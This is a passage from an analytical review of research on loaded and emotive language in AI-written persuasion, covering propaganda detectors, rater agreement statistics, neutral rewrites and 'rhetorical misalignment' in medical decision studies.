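The models' writing often failed to arouse the intended emotion. In the preliminary check, raters perceived a different emotion from the intended one in 74% of cases. In the main experiment, readers reported feeling any emotion in only about half of their responses. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a model's attempts at emotional writing, which is useful for assessing models but is weaker evidence of what happens when readers feel the emotion.

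Some of the fall in F1 may have causes other than weaker scrutiny. If a rewrite changed the reasoning, a reader who correctly described the new version would be marked wrong. Readers were also supposed to choose "none" when they noticed a fallacy outside the list of five. Many lists of fallacies include the appeal to emotion, so a careful reader could have objected to the emotional language itself and had to answer "none".

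The experiment also included no sound arguments. A reader who becomes less willing to call anything fallacious will miss more fallacies, but will also mislabel fewer sound arguments as fallacious. Without sound arguments to test this, we can't tell whether emotional wording made readers worse at judging or only more lenient. They did become less able to tell one fallacy from another, which suggests that their judgment got somewhat worse.

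### Confidence without better judgement

Features of a message other than emotion can also leave people surer than they should be. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people to judge whether 40 factual claims were true and offered them advice in eight rhetorical patterns. These included stating the key fact directly, explaining it step by step, asking questions, leaving something out and drawing attention to a side issue.

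People judged 56% of the claims correctly before advice and 72% after it. Their confidence rose with every pattern of advice, including those that did not reliably improve their answers. Probing questions gave them no measurable help, and the pattern they liked best, which surrounded the relevant fact with distracting detail, produced no reliable improvement.

One pattern of advice clearly raised people's accuracy even though it surrounded the correct information with absurd statements, such as a claim that noble gases are generous and mild-mannered. The researchers suggest that spotting an unreliable adviser made people more careful. If so, obviously overdone wording may put readers on guard, which could also explain why the loaded arguments in Chen and colleagues' experiment were unconvincing.

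Sabouri and colleagues call their study exploratory. They wrote the advice by hand, used only five claims for each pattern, and often changed the information along with the style. None of the patterns tested emotive wording. Still, the rise in confidence is relevant to the claim-filled conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. If advice makes people more confident even when it doesn't help them, a calm, detailed answer could also make them more confident while giving them false statistics.

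### How to separate wording from information

The evidence is consistent with the idea that persuasion comes mostly from the claims in a text, while emotional wording makes readers less likely to notice what is wrong with those claims. But these findings come from separate experiments with different participants and measures. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions but didn't measure scrutiny. Chen and colleagues did measure scrutiny, but they asked only how convincing an argument seemed and didn't record whether anyone's opinion changed.

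An experiment could test both wording and information by varying the language and the number of claims separately. Researchers could write four versions of an article about the firm that dismissed 40 staff, two with three factual claims and two with fifteen. In each pair, one version would use plain words and the other loaded words. General remarks would fill out the versions with three claims so that all four were the same length. A third of the claims in every version would be false, and every version would include both sound and faulty inferences.

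Fixed articles would be easier to control than conversations, and they can still change minds. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points. Readers would rate their support for a petition against the firm, then mark the claims they doubted and the conclusions they thought did not follow. If opinions varied as much as in the third study, the experiment would need about 1,900 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between plain and loaded wording.

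If information persuades people, the articles with fifteen claims should win more support in either style. If loaded words weaken scrutiny, readers of the loaded versions should accept more false claims and faulty inferences without getting better at recognising sound ones. If they accept more of both the sound and the unsound, that would show only that loaded words make people more lenient.

A fifth version would help explain why claims persuade. It would contain fifteen true claims that are irrelevant to the dispute, such as the year the firm opened and the number of seats in its canteen. If these won as much support as fifteen relevant claims, readers would be responding to the appearance of evidence. The firm's critics could then mislead people with a text that contained no loaded words or false statements.

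## Whether loaded language can be recognised from the text

An experiment that compares loaded and plain versions of an article needs a way to tell them apart. Researchers who write both versions can rely on their own judgment, but an assessor with thousands of AI-written messages needs a method that a program can apply. Programs usually count words from an emotion dictionary, label phrases by rhetorical technique, or pick which of two texts sounds more persuasive.

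### Counting words from a dictionary

The best-known word counter is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). It has word lists for categories such as positive emotion, anxiety, anger and causation, and calculates what percentage of a text's words fall into each. A 200-word leaflet with six words from the anger list scores 3% for anger. Brady and colleagues counted moral and emotional words on Twitter in much the same way. The method takes little computing power and always gives the same answer for the same text, and anyone can check how a text got its score.

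A program that counts emotional words also makes many mistakes. It finds little to count in "The firm threw 40 people onto the street" because no single word looks emotional. It counts two emotional words in "Nobody at the firm was angry or afraid", although the sentence denies both emotions. It scores the ironic remark "How kind of the firm to give 40 people the whole winter off" as friendly because of the word "kind". It also gives a report that quotes a union leader calling the managers "vicious cowards" the same score as one in which the reporter calls them that herself.

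A comparison of 12 models shows how hard the counts can be to interpret. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) asked the models for emotional arguments, rational arguments, or arguments of no particular kind on topics such as abortion, the death penalty and climate change. They then used LIWC to count words about feeling, as a sign of emotional persuasion, and words about thinking, as a sign of rational persuasion.

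When models were asked for emotional arguments, they used the most words about feeling. They also used the most words in nearly every category meant to indicate rational persuasion, including insight, certainty and tentativeness. For most models, only causal words such as "because" were less common in the emotional arguments. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that emotional prompts can still lead a model to produce complex rational arguments.

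The word lists suggest a simpler explanation. LIWC counts "think" and "feel" as insight words, "would" as a sign of discrepancy and "if" as tentative. "Think how you would feel if it were your sister" therefore scores very high for rational persuasion, although it is mainly an appeal to the reader's imagination. If many of the emotional arguments contained sentences like this, the counts reflect a way of addressing the reader and are weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning.

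Unexpectedly, angry words were more common in the rational arguments than in the emotional ones, and for most models they were most common when the request named no style. However, only the requests that named a style described the reader's gender and personality, so the style may not explain the whole difference.

Four of the researchers also read 517 of the replies, looking for six well-known principles of influence. At least three of them found an appeal to what other people do or think in 59% of the replies, and an appeal to authority in 46%. Counting emotional words would easily miss such appeals, since "Most of your neighbours have already signed" contains none.

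### Labelling phrases by technique

American writers on propaganda were listing its devices in the 1930s. Alfred and Elizabeth Lee, for example, analysed the speeches of the radio priest Father Coughlin in *The Fine Art of Propaganda* (1939). In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019), Giovanni Da San Martino and colleagues turned such lists into labels that a program could learn. They argued that marking the exact phrases would detect propaganda more reliably than judging whole articles, and would let a program show readers why it had flagged an article.

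Annotators marked where 18 propaganda techniques from the literature, including loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear, occurred in 451 news articles. *Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles* (2021) reports that the articles contained 20,110 sentences. The marked passages could overlap or run across several sentences. In "This gang of managers threw 40 people onto the street", an annotator might mark "gang of managers" as name-calling and the rest as loaded language.

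Da San Martino and colleagues defined loaded language as "using words or phrases with strong emotional implications to influence an audience". This is broader than a definition limited to words that a less charged word for the same thing could replace. It covers "massacre" even when soldiers have shot 30 unarmed villagers and no milder word is as accurate. Because the definition includes "to influence an audience", annotators also have to guess the writer's purpose from the text. The definition is narrower in another respect, because words such as "traitor" usually count as name-calling instead. Neither label records what a word assumes or whether the article supports that assumption, which Macagno and Walton would want to know.

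Loaded language is very common in this kind of data. *Fine-Tuned Neural Models for Propaganda Detection at the Sentence and Fragment levels* (2019) describes an enlarged version of the collection, drawn from 13 outlets that a media-rating site considered propagandistic and 35 that it did not. The 350 articles used to train programs contained 2,115 instances of loaded language (about six per article) and 1,085 of name-calling (about three per article).

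The collection became the basis of public competitions at SemEval, a series of workshops where teams test their programs on the same data. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) set two tasks. In the first, a program had to find the passages that contained propaganda. In the second, it received a passage in context and had to name the technique from a list of 14. Of the 250 teams that signed up, 44 submitted results. *SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Piskorski et al., 2023) extended the list to 23 techniques and required programs to identify those used in each paragraph of news articles in nine languages. 41 teams took part.

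*When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) reports that the best F1 score in the 2020 competition was 0.62. F1 combines precision and recall, and is the same measure used for the readers who looked for fallacies in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A score of 0.62 is less poor than it sounds, because a program learns from human labels and can hardly be more consistent than they are.

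### How far raters agree

Suppose two raters each read 100 sentences about the dismissals and mark those that contain loaded language.

| | Rater B marks it | Rater B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A marks it | 20 | 10 |
| Rater A does not | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 sentences out of 100. But some of this agreement would occur even if they marked sentences at random. Each rater marks 30% of the sentences, so by chance both would mark 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and neither would mark 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%. *Cohen's kappa* expresses how much of the possible improvement on chance the raters achieved:

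κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It matters most when a label is rare. If two raters read 100 sentences, both mark the same two as loaded, and each marks five more that the other does not, they agree on 90 of the 100. But chance agreement would be about 87%, so kappa is only about 0.23.

The same example helps in interpreting the competition scores. If we treat Rater A's marks as correct, Rater B finds 20 of the 30 loaded sentences, and 20 of her 30 marks are right, so her F1 is 0.67. A program that scored 0.62 against Rater A would match his marks nearly as well as another person did.

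The annotators of the 2019 collection had a harder task, because they also had to decide where each passage began and ended. Jose and colleagues report their agreement using gamma, a statistic similar to kappa that accounts for these boundaries. Gamma was initially between 0.30 and 0.34 for the passages alone, and between 0.24 and 0.28 when agreement also required choosing the same technique. After a third person helped to reconcile the labels, the figures rose to between 0.39 and 0.76. The initial figures are better evidence of what people see in a text independently, since discussion can produce agreement even on a doubtful reading.

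### Propaganda written by language models

Jose and colleagues used the 2019 collection to train a detector for six techniques. Its F1 was only 0.30 for finding the exact phrases, but averaged 0.82 for deciding whether a sentence contained a given technique, with 0.80 for loaded language. The detector is therefore more useful for estimating how loaded an article is than for showing an editor which words to change.

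GPT-4o, Mistral Small 3 and Llama 3.1 then wrote about 1,000 news topics, once as propaganda and once neutrally. A second detector, which judged whole articles, recognised 99% of the propaganda by GPT-4o and Mistral, and 77% of Llama's. It also wrongly flagged 25% of Mistral's neutral articles and 14% of Llama's, but none of GPT-4o's. Several other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused to write the propaganda.

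A detector of propaganda techniques found more loaded language, exaggeration and appeals to national feeling in articles by GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral than in human-written propaganda. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as the human writers did, but Llama and Mistral called people names less often. The researchers had asked the models for extreme and one-sided articles, whereas the human articles came from ordinary propaganda sites, so the comparison can't show that models are naturally more emotive than people.

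Three people from the researchers' own group checked the technique detector on 200 of Llama's articles. For loaded language, kappa was 0.77 between one pair of people and 0.66 between another, and between 0.70 and 0.75 for the detector against each person. These figures compare how many loaded phrases each rater found in an article, in bands from none to four or more, so two raters who marked three phrases each would agree perfectly even if they marked different ones. The figures may therefore not be the great improvement on the 2019 annotators that they appear to be. For the technique of casting doubt on someone's credibility, agreement between the detector and one rater was 0.03, and the researchers left that technique out of their main results.

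The detector's mistakes show that it identifies wording better than the writer's purpose in using it. It could label a report that fans had called a goalkeeper "useless" as name-calling, although the reporter was only passing on the insult. It marked a statement that sugar prices were "languishing" as loaded language. It labelled a message about praying for "our state" after an earthquake as an appeal to national feeling, and it had trouble distinguishing alarmism from factual reports about the risk of another earthquake. Making that distinction requires knowing how great the risk was, and the sentence may not contain that information.

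Jose and colleagues also tried to stop models from writing propaganda. Instructing GPT-4o not to write it, through the system prompt, made almost no difference. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, worked much better on Llama. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained it to imitate neutral articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to favour a neutral article over a propagandistic one on the same topic. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combined both kinds of training. The researchers then asked each version for propaganda on 250 new topics.

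| Training | Articles classed as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two people read 50 of the ORPO model's articles without knowing how the detector had classified them. One classified 49 as not propaganda, and the other classified all 50 that way. The training therefore seems to have changed more than the features the detector uses. Still, the detector's results can differ from the count of techniques. The DPO model used slightly fewer techniques than the SFT model, but the detector classified twice as many of its articles as propaganda. An article can also mislead by leaving out every fact on one side, which none of the six techniques covers.

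### When the persuasion is subtle

A program that learns from blatant examples may fail on quieter ones. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues tested this in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026), using about 65,000 model-written texts in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. They started with texts that people had labelled as persuasive, and had models paraphrase them, make their persuasion subtler or stronger, or write new persuasive texts on the same points. Four models then classified each text as persuasive or not, with no labelled examples to learn from. Half the texts they saw were persuasive. The table gives the models' F1 scores for texts based on English news.

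| Detector | Human-written | Subtler rewrite | Stronger rewrite | Newly written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Across all the English data, which also included diplomats' posts and arguments from a Reddit forum, the subtler rewrites lowered F1 by 20% on average. Paraphrases were about as hard to detect as human persuasion, and newly written persuasion was 10% easier. The other five languages showed the same pattern, and subtle rewriting lowered scores by 9% to 43%, depending on the language and the detector.

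Gemma's and Gemini's scores held up much better than those of the other two detectors, possibly because both models called most texts persuasive. If half the texts are persuasive and the scores are F1 for the persuasive class, a program that labels every text persuasive would score 0.67, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Gemma and Gemini would then have done slightly worse than that program on the subtle news rewrites. On the Reddit arguments, all four detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.67 even for human writing, so they showed almost no ability to tell persuasive posts from the rest. Nearly everyone on that forum is arguing for something, which probably makes "persuasive" a poor label for separating one post from another.

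The detector may also have scored low on subtle rewrites because some of them removed the persuasion instead of disguising it, in which case the detector was right to answer no. Human annotators checked 400 of the English texts of all kinds and judged that about 98% met the requirements for persuasion. This only weakens the explanation, because the annotators had to know what instruction each text was meant to follow, and knowing that a text is supposed to persuade subtly makes it easier to find persuasion in it.

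Modzelewski and colleagues also compared the grammar and vocabulary of the English texts. The stronger rewrites contained more comparative and superlative adverbs, such as "faster" and "best", than the human originals. The subtler ones used "might" more often and used more plain statements in place of exclamations and rhetorical questions. Careful, honest prose also has these features, so a detector that treated "might" as a sign of manipulation would flag scientists who admit uncertainty.

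### Asking which of two texts is more persuasive

People often find it easier to compare two texts than to name the technique used in one. Raters may disagree about whether "threw 40 people onto the street" is loaded language or exaggeration, but still agree that it is stronger than "dismissed 40 people". Pauli and colleagues therefore asked their raters only to compare two texts and say whether the difference was marginal, moderate or heavy.

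The three raters' answers were each scored from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie, and then averaged. An average near zero can mean that the texts are similar or that the raters disagree. Ratings of 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33, and so do ratings of 3, 1 and −3, though the second group is sharply divided. An assessor should therefore keep the individual ratings as well as the average.

Raters agreed fairly well, with a *Krippendorff's alpha* of 0.61. Alpha resembles kappa, but works with more than two raters and can treat small differences between ratings as less serious than large ones. The figure somewhat overstates agreement, because the researchers replaced batches of ratings in which any two raters had a kappa of 0.2 or less. This is a sensible way to exclude careless workers, but it can also exclude careful ones who see the texts differently.

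The scoring program trained on these ratings ranked pairs much as people did, with a correlation of 0.85. The difference in length between the two texts, a crude guide to persuasive style, gave a correlation of only 0.39. The program also worked well on kinds of text excluded from its training. It tended to underestimate the largest differences, though, so it may be least accurate on the most heavily loaded rewrites.

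A comparison of style, like a word count, doesn't show whether the style is justified. Raters would choose the neighbour's shout over the landlord's message whether or not the stairs were on fire. The comparison also doesn't show why raters chose a text, which could be for its loaded words, its confident claims or a vivid example.

### Changing one detail of the request

Comparing two texts is more informative when the requests for them differ in only one way. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for persuasive messages, such as one inviting a sibling to learn a language, and changed only whether the recipient was male or female. An LLM judge compared each pair of replies on 19 features of style, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. The researchers also requested arguments on political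 issues for male or female audiences, but left three models out of the analysis because they refused so many of these requests.

Every model showed a similar difference. Messages to women tended to be more affectionate, polite and emotional, and to focus more on relationships, while messages to men tended to be more direct and to rely more on logic, practical goals and personal achievement. In one example, the brother reads that a new language will help his career, while the sister reads about quality time together. One model, GPT-5 mini, showed much the same pattern in 15 other languages.

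An LLM judge might find these stereotypes because it has the same biases. To check this, the researchers replaced words such as "man" and "woman" in one model's replies with neutral ones, and the judge's findings hardly changed. A judge from a different company gave broadly similar results, with correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments. Human raters, who answered simpler questions such as which message sounded warmer, also saw the difference.

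These checks make it likely that the difference in style is real. They don't show that the warmer message is more manipulative or more effective, which the researchers did not try to measure. But the design comes close to the kind of test Klenk's account requires, because it shows what a model would have written in other circumstances. The recipient's sex has almost no bearing on whether they have good reason to learn a language. If changing that detail alone shifts the message's emphasis from careers to quality time, something other than the recipient's reasons is influencing the wording.

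The researchers also varied the sender's honesty. In each request, the user either stated a motive sincerely or admitted to faking it. Across models, the messages for pretenders tended to be more emotional and playful, but some models wrote in much the same style for both groups. An assessor who saw only a finished message from one of those models would have little chance of telling whether the sender was honest.

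### Whether political opponents would agree

The agreement figures so far come from raters who have much in common. Jose and colleagues' three raters belonged to one research group. They labelled 500 real news articles to help train the propaganda detector, and their kappa for whether an article was propaganda rose from about 0.6 to about 0.85 when they labelled the articles again after discussing their disagreements. Pauli and colleagues required their raters in the earlier study to have a degree in the arts or humanities, and acknowledge that the group was demographically narrow. Similar raters may agree because a text is plainly loaded, or because they share a sense of which words are normal. For example, a government's supporters may be more likely than its opponents to notice that "regime" is loaded.

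To find out which explanation is right, researchers could recruit equal numbers of raters from the left and right and show them sentences from outlets on both sides, with the outlets' names removed. They would then calculate kappa separately for pairs of raters from the same side and pairs from opposite sides. If kappa were about 0.6 for both, the label would reflect something people recognise regardless of their politics. If it were 0.6 within each side but 0.3 between them, the label would partly measure distance from the rater's own views. A program trained on labels from one side would then reproduce that side's idea of neutral language.

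A study with 100 sentences could easily miss a moderate gap between the groups, because a kappa of 0.52 would have a margin of error of about 0.19 either way. With 1,000 sentences, the margin falls to about 0.06. Researchers could also change the party in some sentences at random, so that half the raters read about a Republican governor's "reckless scheme" and half about a Democratic governor's. Any difference in how often they marked the phrase would then come from the party, not the words.

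The usual definition of loaded language combines two questions that assessors should ask separately about each phrase: whether it is emotionally strong, and whether it is stronger than the facts justify. Political opponents might well agree that "massacre" is a strong word for a killing of villagers but disagree about whether the villagers were armed. Political disagreement about the first question would be a serious problem for automatic detection, but disagreement about the second is to be expected, and no program could settle it by reading the sentence alone.

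### Whether the labels predict anything about readers

Labels for persuasion techniques can help to predict whether a text is disinformation. In *PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025), five models looked for six groups of techniques in a text before deciding whether it was disinformation. This improved detection by an average of 15% over competing methods, although the models were far from perfect at identifying the techniques, with an F1 of 0.66 when given only the names of the groups and 0.72 when given definitions. One of the groups, "manipulative wording", includes words that are loaded, exaggerated, confusing or simply "non-neutral". Under most philosophical accounts of manipulation, such wording couldn't be called manipulative until someone had checked the facts, the writer's aims or the effect on readers.

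A link between certain wording and disinformation is useful for finding texts to check, but it doesn't show that the wording affects readers. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded conversations and measured how far each person's opinion moved. Researchers could label the loaded phrases in these conversations without seeing the outcomes, then test whether the number of phrases predicts opinion change after controlling for the topic and the number of factual claims. A positive result would still be a correlation, so they would need to give some readers a version with only the labelled phrases changed to confirm that the phrases had an effect.

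Loaded language may have effects worth measuring besides changes in opinion. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, loaded words made fallacies harder to identify without making the arguments more convincing. A label might therefore predict what readers overlook better than what they come to believe. Researchers could also ask readers of "threw 40 people onto the street" to estimate how much notice and pay the workers received. If labelled phrases led readers to wrong estimates, that would show that the labelled words mislead. An assessor would have no reason to treat a high count of labelled phrases as a warning about the text's effects if the phrases didn't change readers' estimates, scrutiny or opinions.

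## Whether there is a neutral wording to compare a text with

To find out whether a loaded phrase misleads readers, researchers need a version of the text without it. An assessor who follows Stevenson's theory needs one too, because she judges a text by what remains when its charged wording is removed. A *neutral rewrite* removes that wording and keeps the text's information. Any competent editor can make a text calmer, but it is less clear that she can do so without losing information or adding her own slant.

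### Rewriting an appeal for a library

Suppose a campaign group prints this on a leaflet: "Heartless officials are gutting our library's hours, robbing 3,000 children of their only refuge to save a measly £120,000."

The charged words are "heartless", "gutting", "robbing", "only refuge" and "measly". "Our" is milder, but it encourages readers to think of the library as theirs and the officials as outsiders. An editor might write instead: "Officials are cutting the library's opening hours to save £120,000. Three thousand children use the library."

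She has already had to guess that the 3,000 children use the library, because the leaflet doesn't say so. They might hold library cards, live nearby, or have visited once last summer. She has also removed several claims along with the emotional charge.

| Removed wording | What someone could check | What people could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "only refuge" | Whether the children have another safe, free place to go | Whether a place to do homework counts as a refuge |
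| "gutting" | How many hours the library will lose | Whether that is a severe cut |
| "robbing" | Whether children use the hours that will go | Whether they are entitled to them |
| "measly" | What share of the budget £120,000 is | Whether the saving is too small to justify the harm |
| "heartless" | Whether the officials considered the children | Whether they gave them enough weight |

"Only" is the easiest of these to check. If a youth club across the road opens every afternoon, the claim is false and the editor was right to remove it. If there is nowhere else, she removed the leaflet's best reason for keeping the library open.

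"Measly" is mainly a judgement, which facts can inform but not settle. The saving is £40 for each of the 3,000 children. The total would be 0.06% of a council budget of £200 million, but 40% of a library budget of £300,000. If an editor replaces "measly" with one of these percentages, the new wording is plain and accurate but still favours one side.

Some of what she removed was only emotional charge. If the leaflet had said that the library would open for 20 hours a week instead of 50, and that this was a severe cut, "gutting" would have added only an image of someone cleaning a fish, and perhaps some disgust. "Heartless" is harder to divide this way because, like "cruel", it is a thick term, which describes and condemns at once.

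### Where two careful editors would differ

Suppose two editors with no stake in the library each rewrite the leaflet. Ruth leaves out any claim the leaflet doesn't support. Daniel keeps every claim he can find and puts it in plain words.

Ruth writes: "The council is reducing the library's opening hours to save £120,000. About 3,000 children use the library."

Daniel writes: "Council officials are making large cuts to the library's opening hours to save £120,000. Campaigners say this is too little to justify the harm to 3,000 children, who have no other safe place to go."

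Neither version contains an obviously loaded word, but Daniel's readers are more likely to oppose the cut. Both writers are following a sensible rule, yet Ruth could object that Daniel has repeated an unchecked claim, and he could reply that she has turned a complaint into an announcement.

They would probably disagree about smaller choices too. "Reducing" sounds gentler than "cutting". "Officials" suggests unelected staff, while "the council" includes the councillors whom residents voted for. "Save" presents lower spending as a benefit. "Campaigners say" correctly attributes the claim but may also make readers doubt it. The order matters too, since readers may think more about the children if the text ends with them than if it ends with the money.

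An experiment would be better with both rewrites than with only one. Suppose 60% of people sign a petition after reading the original leaflet, 55% after reading Daniel's version and 35% after reading Ruth's. The charged wording would then account for about 5 points, and the claims Ruth left out would account for about 20. A researcher who had only Ruth's version would attribute all 25 points to emotive language. Stevenson would be interested in the 5 points, while Macagno and Walton would be more interested in the 20.

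### Comparing a text with rational use of its information

A different approach is to compare what people decide after reading a text with what they would decide if they used its information well. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines *rhetorical misalignment* as a model's wording leading people to worse decisions than rational use of the same information would. The loss is the payoff from rational use minus the payoff people actually get.

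For example, suppose a treatment succeeds in 70% of cases. Success is worth +10, failure −10, and declining the treatment 0. A doctor who uses this information rationally will treat, because the expected payoff is positive:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

Suppose a model describes the treatment in a way that makes 30% of doctors decline it. The other 70% still get 4 on average, so the average payoff for all the doctors is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, and the loss is 4 − 2.8 = 1.2. If all the doctors would have declined without the model's information, the information still raised their average payoff by 2.8, out of a possible 4.

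In theory, this definition needs no neutral wording and doesn't favour calm language. If a dry statement of the success rate leads 30% of doctors to decline and a warmer one leads only 10% to decline, the warmer one has the smaller loss, at 0.4. By the same standard, a neighbour who shouts "Get out or you'll burn to death!" does better than a landlord who reports "a thermal event" if the shout gets more tenants to escape.

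The definition measures bad decisions rather than manipulation. A wording that frightens people into the right choice causes no loss, but on Noggle's account the writer is manipulative if he was trying to arouse a fear he thought excessive.

It also requires someone to say what each outcome is worth. This is reasonable for a medical question with one right answer, but people disagree about how many library hours are worth £120,000. The word "measly" is meant to influence that judgement. An assessor could use each reader's own values, but if the leaflet changes those values, she has to decide whether the old or new ones should count.

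Even with medical facts, it is easy to change the information by accident when rewording a statement. To illustrate framing, Cheng and colleagues contrast "70% of patients improve" with "30% of patients experience adverse effects" and treat the two as describing the same data. But a patient can improve and also have adverse effects, and a patient who doesn't improve may have none. A doctor who responds differently to the two statements may therefore be responding to the different information in them, not to the framing.

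### A study with medical questions

Cheng and colleagues looked for rhetorical misalignment in people using sample questions from the American medical licensing examination. They recruited 162 participants who reported medical training or clinical experience, and collected 939 responses. For each question, a participant chose an answer, read an analysis that one of eight models had written in advance, and could then change the answer. After seeing the correct answer, participants explained any change they had made.

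The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%, but some people changed a correct answer to a wrong one. These changes made up 2.81% of responses on average across the models, ranging from none for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% for a version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

This can't be read as the harm done by wording, because the models' own answers were wrong in 35% of trials. Among participants who began with the correct answer, 10.3% switched to a wrong one when the model was wrong, and 5.6% did so when the model was right. The published percentages work out to only about 30 harmful changes in total, and roughly half of those followed a wrong answer from the model. The content of those wrong answers may have misled people, however the model phrased it.

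The changes that followed a correct answer are more interesting, but they may not come from wording either. No comparison group reconsidered the questions without reading an analysis. Participants got more than half the questions wrong at first, so many were probably unsure, and some would have abandoned a correct guess on second thoughts.

Participants' explanations suggest that content mattered. One person gave up a correct answer about cervical cancer after reading the technical, unemotional statement that a virus disrupts "normal cell cycle regulation", which seemed to point to another option. Another, answering about a patient with earwax who reported hearing well, changed the answer because the model raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss, a claim that would have been just as speculative in other words.

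The most common pattern was deference to the AI as an expert or reliable source, which appeared in 58.9% of the explanations the researchers classified. Cheng and colleagues link this to authority bias, but deference is a mistake only if people trust a source more than its record justifies. GPT-5.1 answered 86.7% of its questions correctly, so a participant who was right less than half the time would usually have done better by deferring to it.

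### Simulated readers and a neutral baseline

Cheng and colleagues used simulated decision-makers to separate wording from information. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse all 363 exam questions, divided each analysis into small factual claims, and used an LLM to rewrite the claims in a neutral style. The eight models then each presented the same claims in their own words.

Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, itself one of the eight models, read each presentation and answered the question. The researchers told one version to reason by the rules of probability, and told the other that it had common human biases, such as relying too much on the first thing it read. They took different answers from the two versions as a possible sign of rhetorical misalignment. The table gives results for five of the eight models.

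| Model that presented the information | "Rational" reader correct | "Biased" reader correct | Readers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 91.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.6% | 94.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.1% | 84.8% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1% | 74.0% | 14.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT) | 76.8% | 71.0% | 16.0% |

The gap was negligible for the strongest models and about 6 points for some small ones. For most models, the two readers disagreed more often when the model also chose what information to include. For GPT-5.1, disagreement rose from 1.1% to 9.9%. This suggests that a capable model's choice of content gives a biased reader more chances to make a mistake than its choice of words does.

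The fixed-information results don't establish Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that language alone can affect decisions. One reason is that the results cover the eight models' presentations but not the neutral claims themselves. If the two readers had scored 80% and 75% on the neutral claims, about 5 of the 6 points for Llama 3.1 8B would have been there without its wording, because one reader was instructed to be biased.

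The information also seems to have varied. The "rational" reader's accuracy ranged from 74.9% to 93.6%, depending on which model had presented the facts. A rational reader should do equally well with the same facts however a model words them, so either the weaker models left out or distorted some claims, or the "rational" reader was itself sensitive to wording. Either way, the gap between the two readers is an unreliable measure of the loss that the theory defines.

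As a check, the researchers gave both readers 60 simplified problems, worded neutrally or in ways meant to trigger a particular bias, and had an LLM judge whether the readers' reasoning showed that bias. The LLM found the bias in 91% of the "biased" reader's answers with neutral wording, and in 92% to 94% with the slanted wordings. Because this reader reasoned in much the same way whatever the wording, it is poorly suited to detecting the effects of wording.

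Finally, the neutral claims were not always faithful to the originals.

| Original | Neutral version | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "a perfect match for Gilbert Syndrome" | "consistent with Gilbert syndrome" | A near-certain diagnosis becomes a possible one |
| "pathognomonic for ALS" | "characteristic of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis" | A sign that is enough to identify the disease becomes a typical one |
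| "suggests denial" | "may indicate body image distortion or denial" | The claim is weaker and has a second explanation |
| "notorious" for outbreaks in "settings like summer camps" | "known to cause outbreaks in congregate settings" | The charge has gone, but so has the example of a camp |

Some of these changes may be improvements, since the original could have overstated the evidence. But they change the information as well as the style. The last one removes a detail that is useful because one exam question is about a boy who falls ill after a week at summer camp. The LLM seems to have treated confidence as rhetoric. A confident tone can mislead, but "pathognomonic" means that a sign is enough to establish the diagnosis, and a doctor who reads "characteristic" instead has a reason to be less sure.

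The simulations are still useful for finding texts to test on people. If the two simulated readers often disagree about one model's explanations, researchers have some reason to test those explanations on doctors first. Before the test, the researchers would need to check that every version makes the same claims with the same confidence.

### OpenAI's test with charged questions

AI developers face the same problem as editors whenever someone asks a model about politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, two slanted to the left and two slanted to the right. In each slanted pair, one question is mild and the other is emotionally charged. For border policy, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged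 question from the right begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control."

An LLM judge scores the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and looks for five faults. The two that concern wording most directly are *user escalation*, where the model repeats and strengthens the slant of the question, and *user invalidation*, where it dismisses the person's view, for example by putting their phrase in scare quotes. The other three are presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

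Suppose a resident asks a chatbot, "Why are heartless officials gutting our library?" The chatbot adopts her description if it replies that they are gutting it to save money, but belittles her complaint if it refers to the so-called "gutting". It has to find other words, such as "cutting the opening hours", and a council spokesman may think those unfair too.

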